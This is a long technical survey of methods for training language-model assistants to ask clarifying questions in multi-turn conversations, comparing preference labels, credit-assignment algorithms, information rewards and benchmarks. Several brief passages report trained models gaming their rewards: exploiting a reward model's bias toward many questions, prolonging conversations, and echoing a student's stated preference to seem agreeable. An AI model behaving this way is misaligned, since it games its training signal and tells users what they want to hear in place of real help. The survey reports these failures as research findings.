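The first row is the best evidence about labels. MTPO-τ and multi-turn RLHF both learn from whole-dialogue labels, so the large gap between them comes from the algorithm. With the smaller model, the result for whole-dialogue labels under RLHF is only 4.8 points above an even split, which could be due to luck in training. In a related test with three training runs per method, multi-turn RLHF won 60.1% of comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The 82% for the larger model is much harder to explain by luck.

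Even in the first row, more than the label differs. The single-turn teacher maximises the score of each reply separately, whereas the multi-turn teacher accounts for the rest of the conversation. The test also uses the same instructions as the whole-dialogue labels, which favours the teachers trained on those labels.

However, a better algorithm doesn't make up for poor labels. When Lang and colleagues trained a model on the next-reply labels with Nash-MD, a single-turn algorithm related to MTPO, it won only 37% of comparisons with the model trained by single-turn RLHF. They suggest that Nash-MD did worse because it followed an inaccurate preference model more closely, while RLHF stayed nearer to the starting model.

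### Playing each reply out to the end

Next-reply labels might have done badly only because Gemini was bad at predicting the rest of a conversation. For the second baseline, which removes the need to predict, Lang and colleagues again took two possible replies at the same point, but continued the conversation from each to the end. The judge compared the finished conversations under the original instructions, and the result became a label on the two replies alone.

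This hardly helped. The teacher trained with RLHF on these played-out labels won 48.5% of comparisons with the teacher trained on predictions. It lost 59.2% of comparisons with multi-turn RLHF and 63.4% with MTPO-τ. The judge was Flan-T5 XL, a weaker model whose choices correlate with Gemini's, and Lang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with Gemini as the judge. Still, on this evidence, letting the judge see what happens next isn't enough to make a label on one reply as good as a label on the whole conversation.

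One reason they give is that played-out labels go out of date as the teacher changes, a problem two-turn labels share. Multi-turn RLHF also uses a fixed reward model, but that model scores the current teacher's conversations, so a question can become more valuable as the teacher improves.

The other reason is that the two replies always share the same earlier conversation. A label on the sixth turn can show which reply is better at that point, but not that the lesson would have gone better if the teacher had asked at the start. Chance probably matters too, because with only a few continuations for each reply, a good question can lose because of something unrelated that happens five turns later.

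In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in role-play, where two characters with private goals negotiate or cooperate. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and had GPT-4o score how well the characters met their goals, from 0 to 10. When the trained model played both characters, it scored 7.95 after training on single turns, and 8.29 and 8.28 after training with two methods that used whole conversations. The single-turn pairs came from conversations already played to the end, much like the second baseline in Education Dialogue. When GPT-4o played the other character, the advantage of whole conversations shrank to about 0.2 points.

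A third method, which trained on a short segment of several turns, did best in that study, with a score of 8.56. Ma and colleagues point out that a label on a whole conversation also counts against the good turns in a losing one. A well-chosen question could therefore be penalized because the assistant later made a mistake or the other person behaved differently.

### Whether the teacher learned to ask

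A teacher can win these comparisons without learning how the student wants to learn. Gemini is instructed to reward participation, so a teacher might do well by asking quiz questions. In one sample lesson, the teacher explains personification and asks why authors might use it. That question keeps the student involved but doesn't help the teacher choose how to teach. The published win rates don't distinguish such questions from clarifying ones. Many students also volunteer their preference, such as "Can we do something more hands-on?", so a teacher who listens may not need to ask.

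Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, looked at this more directly. They reused the simulated student and the reward model for finished conversations, but gave each student one of two preferences, described in their prompts as stories and hands-on activities. After each turn, another model estimated the student's preference from the conversation so far. If the teacher had learned to ask, these estimates should have become accurate early in the lesson.

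With multi-turn RLHF, whole-dialogue labels did not teach this teacher to find out what the student wanted. Estimates of the student's preference were somewhat better than chance, but Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to students who stated their preference unprompted. The experiment didn't include MTPO, which might have done better.

Wan and colleagues then added a reward at each turn for any increase in the probability that the estimating model gave to the student's true preference. A question that raised this probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would earn 0.4, before weighting. The teacher learned to ask a question at the first turn, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the teacher's lessons better adapted to the student than the baseline's in 75.25% of comparisons. The figure was 94% for students who preferred stories and 56.5% for those who preferred hands-on activities.

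The original labels may have failed because the judge didn't know what the student wanted. Such a judge can favor a lively hands-on lesson even if the student would have preferred a story. Similarly, an outside rater can favor a response based on a wrong guess if the user never objects.

The labels may instead have favoured asking, but training failed to discover it. The reward is based on increases in a quantity, and in theory such a reward makes the best teacher easier to find without changing which teacher is best overall. If this explanation is right, the teacher that asks should also do better on general conversation quality, which Gemini judged with almost the same instructions as the original labels. It won only 40.25% of those comparisons. A version that rewarded increases in the logarithm of the probability won 57.5%, but Wan and colleagues had chosen which stage of training to test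 partly by conversation quality. These results don't settle which explanation is right.

The added reward didn't always produce sensible questions. In one sample lesson, the student says they usually learn better through stories or games, and the teacher immediately asks, "How do you usually like to learn new things?" When Wan and colleagues rewarded the accuracy of the estimate at every turn, rather than the increase in accuracy, the teacher also learned to prolong the conversation. Another version rewarded certainty in the estimate, whether or not the estimate was right. In a sample from that version, a student asks for stories and games, and the teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too".

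### Who can judge a whole conversation

No person rated the conversations in Education Dialogue. Lang and colleagues argue that human ratings would be irrelevant because the aim was to match Gemini's preferences. That is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but it doesn't show whether people comparing two long conversations would give labels that are as easy to learn from.

*InterMT* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. Its annotators judged conversations that mix text and images, both turn by turn and as a whole, and models learned to predict the turn-level judgements better than the overall ones. This doesn't contradict the results from Education Dialogue, because *InterMT* tested models that predict preferences, not assistants trained on them, and a label that is harder to predict can still be more useful for training.

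The same study found that the language models it tested were poor substitutes for human judges. When choosing between two options, they agreed with people only 50 to 55% of the time on average, for both single turns and whole conversations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and having to judge images may have made the task harder.

Users who label their own conversations know what they wanted. But Lambert reports an open debate about whether the person who writes the prompts should also choose between the replies, since this may encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Using a separate labeller would make multi-turn preferences less practical to collect, because the conversation has to continue in real time.

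Training a model on whole conversations does not remove the need for labels on whole conversations. In one experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a model held complete conversations with a simulated user, but its reward was the average score of its individual replies. The model exploited some of the same weaknesses as in single-turn training, including the reward model's tendency to give higher scores to replies that ask several questions at once.

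Some later studies count questions but don't compare whole-dialogue labels with next-reply ones. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out what a speaker is referring to. Before training, it asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. One trained version asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones. But this task has a known right answer and a known number of necessary questions, which a judge comparing two lessons doesn't have.

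The trained assistants in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) ask users about missing details before generating an image. When they could choose how many questions to ask, they asked at least one in most cases but stopped too early, a problem that would be missed by checking only whether an assistant asks.

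## How a label on a conversation is divided among its turns

When a judge prefers one finished conversation to another, the label doesn't show which replies made the difference. A clarifying question may have rescued the conversation, done nothing or annoyed the user, but training still raises or lowers the probability of asking it. Researchers use the term credit assignment for the problem of working out how much each turn contributed. MTPO, the main algorithm in Education Dialogue, does this more precisely than other methods by estimating how likely each reply is to lead to a preferred conversation.

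### One score for every turn

The simplest method gives every assistant turn the score of the whole conversation. If R is that score, b is a typical score and a₁, a₂ and so on are the assistant's replies, training moves the model in the direction

(R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | conversation so far) + ∇ log π(a₂ | conversation so far) + …]

Each ∇ log π term is the change to the model that most increases the log-probability of one reply. The update makes every reply in the conversation more likely if the conversation's score is above b, and less likely if it is below.

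GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model attempt the same request several times. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then applies the result to every token of that attempt, as Li and colleagues point out in their work on financial questions.

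Suppose an assistant tries the Louisville request four times with a user who means the women's team. It guesses the men's team twice and asks "Men's or women's?" twice, but after one of the questions it misreads a table.

| Attempt | Score | Number applied to every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, then gives the right number | 1 | +1.73 |
| Asks, then gives a wrong number | 0 | −0.58 |
| Guesses the men's team | 0 | −0.58 |
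| Guesses the men's team | 0 | −0.58 |

In the second attempt, training penalizes a good question as much as the wrong number that followed it. But the question gained more in the first attempt than it lost in the second, so training still favors asking over guessing. Over many attempts these errors average out, and training credits a question according to how often it leads to a right answer.

If a question raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, a developer needs about 46 conversations with the question and 46 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. If the question raises the rate only to 55%, the developer needs about 800 of each.

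### Why helpful questions can look harmful

An assistant that asks sensibly will mostly ask when a request is hard to interpret. Its conversations with questions may then fail more often than the others, even if no question did any harm. Here is an invented example with 50 clear and 50 ambiguous requests:

| | Clear requests | Ambiguous requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a question | 5 conversations, 95% succeed | 40 conversations, 70% succeed | 45 conversations, 73% succeed |
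| Without a question | 45 conversations, 95% succeed | 10 conversations, 50% succeed | 55 conversations, 87% succeed |

Asking a clarifying question made no difference on clear requests and raised success by 20 points on ambiguous ones. Yet conversations with questions succeeded 14 points less often overall, because most of them began with an ambiguous request. A developer who looked only at the last column would conclude that questions reduce success. A reward model could learn the same thing from these labels if it detected questions more easily than ambiguity.

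Comparing only conversations with the same opening request corrects this. If the outcomes are independent, asking succeeds and guessing fails in 35% of pairs on ambiguous requests, and the reverse happens in 15%, so asking wins 70% of the pairs that have a winner. On clear requests, asking and guessing win equally often.

Pairing dialogues by opening request doesn't ensure that the two users meant the same thing. If the first user meant the men's team and the second meant the women's, a dialogue in which the assistant happened to guess right for the first can beat one in which it asked the second a question. A fairer comparison keeps the intended meaning the same within each pair and covers all the meanings across pairs. Pairing also can't help when the assistant always guesses, because there are no dialogues with questions to compare.

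In the example, the labels also don't discourage needless questions, because asking about a clear request doesn't make a conversation less likely to be preferred. An assistant that couldn't tell clear requests from ambiguous ones would learn to ask about both. Even in a well-matched pair, the label shows only which conversation was better, not which turn made it better.

### REFUEL: two endings from the same point

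Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, deal with that last problem by making the two conversations identical up to one turn. Their method, REFUEL, picks a turn at random and lets the current model converse with a simulated user until it gets there. The model then writes two replies, y and y′, and continues the conversation from each to the end. A ready-made reward model scores both complete conversations. Training minimises

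{ (1/η) × [log(π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x) / πₜ(y′ | x))] − [R − R′] }²

where x is the shared conversation, πₜ is the model before the update, η sets the size of the step, and R and R′ are the two scores. Everything before the two replies is the same, so it can't affect the comparison. Later turns still add luck, but on average R − R′ equals the true difference in value between the replies.

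REFUEL fits the average difference in scores rather than counting wins, so an assistant trained with it can learn when a question is worth asking. With the earlier penalties of 0.5 for a correction and 0.1 for a question, the assistant would learn to ask when the most likely reading is right 60% of the time, and to guess when it is right 90% of the time. But one pair is poor evidence. In the 60% case, it takes about 24 pairs for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

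Education Dialogue's second baseline also played two replies out to the end, without much success. But REFUEL generates new conversations with the updated model, so its comparisons go out of date less. Gao and colleagues tested the importance of this with a similar method that started from logged conversations. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original Llama 3 8B on 500 opening requests:

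| Training | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the last reply of logged conversations | 51.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| Replies played to the end, from logged conversations | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

The win rate at each turn has a standard error of about 2 points, so REFUEL's advantage over the similar method is modest. The DPO result is more striking because training on only the last reply, as developers commonly do, made the model worse.

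REFUEL has a lower win rate at the first turn and a higher one at the fifth. This may be because it reuses its earlier calculations while the other models start again, as in the sample conversations Gao and colleagues discuss. The same pattern might appear if REFUEL had learned to ask clarifying questions first, but Gao and colleagues didn't measure those.

The simulated user also gave the model little reason to ask clarifying questions. Llama 3.1 70B played the user and was instructed to pretend to be that person and write the next question. The simulated user had no hidden intention, so it couldn't discover that the assistant had guessed wrong. If the assistant asked for clarification, the instruction still called for another question instead of an answer. In a second experiment, the user's messages came from existing datasets and were fixed in advance, so they couldn't respond to a clarifying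 question. REFUEL could teach an assistant when to ask, but only if it is trained with users who know what they want.

### Refit and Swift: weighting logged conversations

Generating new conversations for every update is expensive. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, collect conversations once, score them and train on the results. Their method Refit maximises the average of

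R × [log π(a₁ | conversation so far) + log π(a₂ | conversation so far) + …]

This method is ordinary training on example conversations, except that conversations with higher scores get more weight. Every turn in a conversation gets an equal share of the credit. Because scores are never negative, training doesn't directly make a clarifying question in a low-scoring conversation less likely, but it reinforces that question less than one in a high-scoring conversation.

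In the invented example, 33 conversations with ambiguous requests succeed, and the assistant asks a clarifying question in 28 of them. If Refit fitted these results exactly, the assistant would ask a question on 85% of ambiguous requests, up from 80%. It would still ask one on about 10% of clear requests. Training longer on the same conversations wouldn't raise the 85%, so a developer who wanted a higher rate would have to collect new conversations.

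The result is worse if the logged questions came from a person or model that was better at spotting ambiguity than the assistant in training. An assistant that couldn't tell the two kinds of request apart would learn from the totals, and Refit would reduce its share of questions from 45% to 41% even though asking never hurt.

Swift, the second method, corrects for this. It collects several conversations for each opening request (three in the experiments), then subtracts the group's average score from each conversation's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, much as GRPO does. On average, training on clear requests then neither encourages nor discourages asking, while training on ambiguous ones encourages it. The less perceptive assistant would therefore ask more, including when the request is clear.

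Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on school-level science questions in three-turn conversations. The assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, could ask a simulated teacher questions before answering. GPT-4o scored each training conversation.

| | Right answers, OpenBookQA | Judge's rating (out of 10) | Right answers, SciQA | Judge's rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 4.89 | 6% | 5.47 |
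| Refit | 28% | 4.55 | 24% | 5.03 |
| Swift | 24% | 4.67 | 26% | 4.63 |

Accuracy rose, though the trained models' standard errors were about 6 points. The ratings fell, even though training was meant to increase them, so it is unclear what the assistant learned. The scores also don't measure how often it asked questions or whether those questions were useful.

These are also poor tasks for studying clarification, because an exam question can usually be interpreted in only one way. In separate experiments where the teacher only encouraged the assistant to think harder, Refit and Swift reached 65 to 68% on OpenBookQA and about 92% on SciQA. The fixed length also meant there was no penalty for asking questions. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by a factor below 1 for every turn, which would stop an assistant from asking indefinitely, but they didn't do so here.

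### Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training

In *Learning to Clarify* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues treat asking and answering as two actions and train a model to choose between them. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), starts from conversations in which each assistant turn is labeled with the right action. When a request is ambiguous, the preferred reply is the clarifying question from the dataset, and the rejected reply is a direct answer written by another model.

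During training, the assistant writes its own reply to the same request. If it answers when it should have asked, its answer becomes the rejected reply. If it asks, a simulated user responds, and the exchange continues until the assistant answers. The whole exchange becomes the preferred example if the final answer is good enough, and the rejected one if it isn't. DPO then trains the assistant on the pair.

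A good question followed by a bad answer therefore still ends up on the losing side. But it loses to the dataset's clarifying question and not to a guess, so the pair doesn't teach the assistant to stop asking. If the two questions have the same wording, they even cancel out, because the log-probability of the rejected exchange is a sum:

log π(exchange) = log π(question) + log π(answer | question and user's reply)

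DPO compares this with log π(question) for the preferred side, so training lowers only the probability of the wrong answer. If the wording differs, training also shifts the assistant towards the dataset's wording.

ACT can separate the question from the answer like this only because someone has already labelled when to ask. A direct answer to an ambiguous request always loses, even if it happens to be right and a question would have been a nuisance. ACT therefore can't learn from outcomes when asking is better than guessing. The labels don't have to come from people. When Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the actions, its labels matched the original ones 98.5% of the time, and the results were nearly as good.

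Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B on just 50 conversations from PACIFIC, the financial dataset, and removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The scores for choosing the right action and for answers after a question are both F1, out of 100:

| Training | Choosing whether to ask | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the conversations | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT without the model's own replies | 74.8 | 40.5 |
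| ACT with its own replies, but not the rest of the exchange | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulating the rest of the conversation hardly changed the decision to ask, but it raised the quality of later answers by 7 points. The simulated user worked from a summary of what the person wanted and always cooperated, so the experiment doesn't show how well ACT works when a reply is vague or impatient.

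Zephyr had earlier been through preference training on UltraFeedback, where replies with questions lost slightly more often than they won, but it still learned to ask. After the same ACT training, Zephyr scored 82.2 on choosing whether to ask, and Mistral 7B, the model it was made from, scored 75.7. Zephyr's other training in conversation may explain its lead, but any bias against questions that it got from UltraFeedback was weak enough for 50 conversations to overcome.

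### Good questions and weak answers

ACT was much better at teaching models when to ask than how to use the reply. On a task of writing database queries, a model trained on 250 conversations chose correctly between asking and answering 99.9% of the time, but only 53% of the queries it wrote after a clarification were right.

Su and Healey's two models showed the same gap on PACIFIC. Imitating example dialogues raised how often they asked for clarification on ambiguous questions from 5% or less to roughly 70%, and they still answered about 99% of the clear questions directly. But only 28% of Llama's answers after asking were right, and 18% of Qwen's.

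Further training on dialogues extended with nine synthetic turns raised Llama's figure to 35%. A Llama model was also trained with written reasons for asking or answering at each turn, and given such reasons again during the test. It asked for clarification on 96% of the ambiguous questions, but only 13% of its answers after asking were right, so the reasons evidently didn't help it answer from the table.

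Even a fair label can punish asking. Suppose a conversation scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, with nothing deducted for the question. After training, Llama answered 38% of clear questions correctly. If it did equally well on ambiguous questions once it had the right reading, guessing the most likely reading would lead to a right answer 38% × p of the time, where p is the chance that the user meant that reading. Asking leads to a right answer 28% of the time.

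| Chance that the likeliest reading is right | Llama, guessing | Llama, asking | Qwen, guessing | Qwen, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 28% | 18% | 18% |
| 80% | 30% | 28% | 29% | 18% |

The label favours asking only when p is below about 75% for Llama and about 50% for Qwen, so at 80% it favours guessing for both. If a model used the user's reply perfectly and the question carried no penalty, asking would never do worse than guessing. We can't check the guessing columns directly, because Su and Healey counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as a failure.

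The label is accurate for the current assistant, but an assistant that learns to stop asking clarifying questions no longer produces conversations in which it could learn to use the user's replies. It may therefore never become good enough at using them for asking to be worthwhile. Training it to imitate good dialogues first, or improving its answers separately, could prevent this.

### Rewarding what a question finds out

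Another way to protect a good question from a bad answer is to reward it for the information it brings. Li and colleagues did this in their PACIFIC experiment, where a reward for the final answer alone had taught the model to ask only rarely. Each question earns

log P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the starting model supplies both probabilities. If the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the question's reward is log 3, or about 1.1, before weighting. The reward stays the same even if the assistant then makes an arithmetic mistake. The copy is frozen so that the reward doesn't drift as the model in training changes.

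This reward is better at teaching the model what to ask than when to ask. Li and colleagues subtract from each question's reward the average for all the questions the model asked in its attempts at the same request. A question gains only if its reward is above that average, and the gains and losses cancel overall. The model therefore has to learn when to ask from the final score and from the separate bonus for asking about ambiguous questions.

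Adding the information reward to that bonus raised overall F1 from 74.4 to 79.5. The model asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous questions, up from 76%, but also on about 26% of clear ones, up from 17%. Since only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, it would ask for clarification on about 36 of every 100 questions, and about 22 of those requests would be needless.

The simulated user knew the intended reading, and computing the reward required the right answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a similar reward that also uses a simulated user's replies and probabilities with and without the clarification. Any reward of this kind can favour questions that draw out a hint, as may have happened with the two-turn labels on AmbigQA.

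A different measure counts how many possible meanings a question rules out. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues train a model to outline the object that a user wants in a video. A request for "the red car" is ambiguous if there are several. With N equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, and the reward is the share of it that the conversation removes:

(log₂ N at the start − log₂ N at the end) / log₂ N at the start

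Narrowing eight cars to two removes two of the three bits of uncertainty and earns a reward of 0.67. A second reward is the share of questions that ruled out at least one candidate. These measures make sense when every candidate needs a different response, but they can overvalue a question in other tasks. If Louisville's two teams had won the same number of championships, "Men's or women's?" would remove a full bit of uncertainty without changing the answer.

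With a reward for the final result alone, the model tended to stop too early or repeat itself. In one example it kept asking about the same orange bicycle after the user had said no. The additional rewards improved both its accuracy, on a 100-point scale, and its efficiency:

| Training | Accuracy of the outline | Questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 46.4 | 3.8 |
| With both rewards for questions | 48.9 | 2.8 |
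| With token-level credit as well | 52.0 | 2.5 |

Yang and colleagues call the question rewards "turn-level", but they add them to the score of the whole conversation, so every turn still gets the same total. The improvement in the second row therefore came from a better score. The division among turns changes only in the third row, where a judge writes a critique of each conversation and the model recalculates each token's probability given the critique. Tokens that the critique makes more likely get extra credit in a successful conversation and less blame in a failed one.

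This is one of the few studies here that tested its assistant with people. Five people each talked to it about 150 test requests, and its accuracy averaged 55.1, compared with 53.6 when it talked to a simulated user about the same requests. An untrained model scored 33.9 with the same people. However, these people knew exactly which object they were supposed to want, and users with vaguer requests may not.

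A question can also be valuable because of what it makes possible later. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues let a conversation branch into several possible questions and score each one as

reward for a question = value of the conversation it leads to + reward for details recovered at once

The second part is capped so that one very productive question doesn't dominate the comparison. A question that recovers nothing gets the average value of the branches at that point, minus a penalty for the wasted turn.

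*When to Ask, When to Answer* uses a learned estimate of future reward. Its assistant has to identify an object, such as one jacket among several, and earns 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.1 for each question. With two equally likely jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that reveals the right jacket and then answering correctly earns 0.9. The method credits a question with the average of two numbers. The first is the return that actually followed, and the second is the −0.1 for the question plus the estimated future reward from the situation it led to.

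Suppose that estimate is 0.9 and the assistant picks the wrong jacket. The actual return is −1.1, but the question gets only (−1.1 + 0.8) / 2 = −0.15. If the assistant picks the right one, the question gets 0.85. A single bad answer therefore lowers a good question's credit much less than it would if the question received the full return.

The method also leaves the language model that writes the questions and answers unchanged. It trains only a small addition that chooses between a proposed question and a proposed answer, so a bad decision to ask can't spoil the wording of later questions. The method settled on the right number of questions more consistently than GRPO. But the user in this task is a script that always gives the true answer, and the list of possible objects is known from the start, so estimating the value of a question is much easier than in an open-ended chat.

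## CollabLLM and RegretBench: conversations scored by result and cost

A preference between two conversations shows which one a judge liked better, but not how much a question must improve the result to be worth the user's time. A developer can set that threshold explicitly by scoring each conversation with a formula that gives credit for the result and subtracts a penalty for what it took to reach it. CollabLLM, a training method, and RegretBench, a benchmark, both do this, but they penalize different things.

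### CollabLLM's three-part score

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of task: writing documents, writing code and solving maths problems. Their score for a conversation is

R = task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task result is the document's similarity to a target article, whether the code passes its tests, or whether the maths answer is right. The second term is a penalty that grows with every token (a word or part of one) the user reads or writes, up to a total of 1. For the third term, a language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the assistant engages with the user.

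Wu and colleagues score a reply by averaging R over conversations it might lead to, and they call this average the multiturn-aware reward. For each reply, they sample three continuations of two turns, each turn being a user message and an assistant reply, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. DPO then trains the assistant to produce replies with higher rewards. Unlike REFUEL's simulated user, this one has a goal that the assistant can't see, so it can give an informative answer to a clarifying question.

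The interactivity term can reward questions directly. The judge's instructions reserve the highest of three grades for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and give the lowest to one that asks few. If the grades count as 0, 0.5 and 1, moving up one grade adds 0.5, which offsets the penalty on 1,000 tokens in coding and maths, where λ is 0.0005, and on 5,000 tokens in document writing, where λ is 0.0001.

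Suppose a coding assistant asks a 30-token question and the user answers in 10 tokens. The token penalty for this exchange is 0.02. Even if the answer doesn't improve the code, the question raises the expected score if it has more than a 4% chance of raising the interactivity grade. Late questions can add even less to the penalty because it is capped. In coding and maths, it stops growing at 2,000 tokens, and the trained assistant wrote an average of 2,370 tokens per maths conversation.

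### How far ahead the simulation looks

Wu and colleagues varied the number of simulated turns on the document task, so their experiment can compare several of the labels discussed so far. With no simulated turns, the score covers only the next reply. With one, it also covers the user's answer and the assistant's following reply, like a two-turn label. With two, it also covers the user's reaction to that reply, so a correction such as "No, I meant..." can lower the score for a wrong guess.

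Rewards that took later turns into account led to better documents, fewer tokens and higher interactivity than any of the three rewards that scored only the immediate reply. Including more future turns generally helped, and Wu and colleagues settled on two to balance the benefit against the extra computation.

One example from CollabLLM shows why. A user asks for a Python function that tokenizes a text file, or splits it into words. Reply A provides a function straight away, but the function converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Reply B first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred A, even though it had been told the user's intent. Scoring only the immediate task result gave both replies zero, because A's code was wrong and B had no code yet. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, B scored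 much higher, because the user's answers led to code that passed every test.

The interactivity term can't explain the whole advantage of looking ahead, because one of the immediate rewards also included it. But Wu and colleagues didn't test a version that looked ahead without that term, so we don't know whether the assistant would have learned to ask from the result and the token penalty alone.

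### Better results or just more interaction

The main experiment compared the original model, the same model with a prompt to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, and several trained versions. The last column here is the version trained with DPO on its own replies:

| | Original Llama | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document similarity (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
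| Code passing its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, code | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| Assistant tokens, documents | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Assistant tokens, code | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Assistant tokens, maths | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Wu and colleagues summarise the results as 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% more interactivity than the best baseline. The first figure averages relative gains from low starting points. CollabLLM solved about eight more maths problems out of 200 and twelve more coding problems out of 600 than the prompted model, and each gain is only about one standard error. The rise in interactivity is much larger, but the training rewarded interactivity, so the rise mainly shows that the training worked. The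 drop in tokens, which occurred in all three tasks, is more informative. It suggests that CollabLLM's questions replaced longer text, such as drafts built on wrong assumptions.

The simulated user also made clarifying questions unusually valuable. For document tasks, it was instructed to start with vague or incomplete requests and avoid giving much detail. An assistant trained with such users gets little practice answering clear requests without asking questions first.

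This may explain the results when Wu and colleagues tested the coding version of CollabLLM on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents and then goes home. The user asks "Where did they go when they left?", which could mean when they left the zoo or when the grandparents left the child. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. If one question in five were ambiguous, then in every 100 questions CollabLLM would ask for clarification on about 11 ambiguous ones and about 22 clear ones. GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous questions and 4% of the clear ones.

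### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also paid 201 online workers to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one, which means the prompted model took about 6% longer than the original. Asking more questions therefore didn't save time by itself. One participant complained that the prompted model asked "the same questions over and over".

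The rules of the study favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants first wrote notes on their topic, which the assistant couldn't see. They were instructed to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. They also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so nobody could get a good draft from the first request and leave. The time saved must therefore have come mostly from quicker exchanges rather than fewer ones. The study is good evidence that people prefer this assistant when they have agreed to a long conversation, but someone who wants one quick answer may feel differently.

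### RegretBench and the reference planner

RegretBench, introduced in *One More Turn, Less Regret* in July 2026, scores assistants without training them. Each request has several possible readings, and the benchmark picks one as the user's hidden intent, with all readings equally likely. The assistant can ask up to five questions in its own words, and GPT-5 Nano answers as the user. A program matches each question to a feature that separates the readings, such as the year of a film or the country of a fort. The reward is

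R = (1 for the right reading, 0 for a wrong one) − λ × assistant tokens − penalties

An assistant gets a penalty for asking a question that doesn't help distinguish between the possible readings of a request, for asking again once the intent is clear, and for failing to answer before the limit. It also gets one when the user's reply is uncertain, off topic or contradictory.

Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the assistant's. The planner chooses its questions using the benchmark's list of readings and features, which the assistant never sees. Normalised regret divides this difference by how much the planner's reward exceeds that of the best immediate answer, so 0 means the assistant did as well as the planner and 1 means it did no better than the best immediate answer.

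On factual questions, two models that were right equally often got very different rewards:

| | Right reading | Questions asked | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 0.793 | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.795 | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 | 0.97 |

Llama 4 Scout asked almost one more question per conversation and gained almost nothing from it. About half of its deficit comes from tokens and half from penalties. Its normalised regret was 0.97, barely better than an assistant would score by guessing immediately, even though it found the right interpretation about twice as often.

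Plain regret adds little information beyond the reward. Regret and reward add up to about 0.996 for both models, so the planner almost always found the right reading with almost no penalty. Regret is therefore nearly 1 minus the reward. It would be more informative if the planner were as uncertain as the assistant about what a request might mean.

Token cost can also measure something other than the burden that questions place on the user. K2-Think V2, the model with the strongly negative reward, asked 3.4 times as many questions as GPT 4.1, but its token cost was 40 times as high. The number of turns explains only a small part of that difference. The token count may include reasoning that the model writes before replying, which costs the developer money but which the user doesn't have to read.

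### Vague and contradictory users

RegretBench's developers repeated the test with users who gave vague answers and with users who sometimes contradicted themselves. Both models in this test asked more questions and scored lower:

| | Cooperative | Vague | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reward | 0.566 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, questions | 1.07 | 1.98 | 2.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, reward | 0.565 | 0.529 | 0.490 |
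| Llama 4 Maverick, questions | 1.63 | 2.03 | 2.47 |

Accuracy changed much less. Between cooperative and contradictory users, Maverick's success rate fell by 0.6 percentage points, which accounts for about 8% of its lost reward. Lower accuracy accounts for about 24% of Qwen's lost reward. The rest came from extra tokens and penalties, including penalties for the user's unhelpful replies. An assistant trained on this score could learn to ask difficult users fewer questions. That is sensible if another question won't help, but it's a problem if those are the users the assistant understands least.

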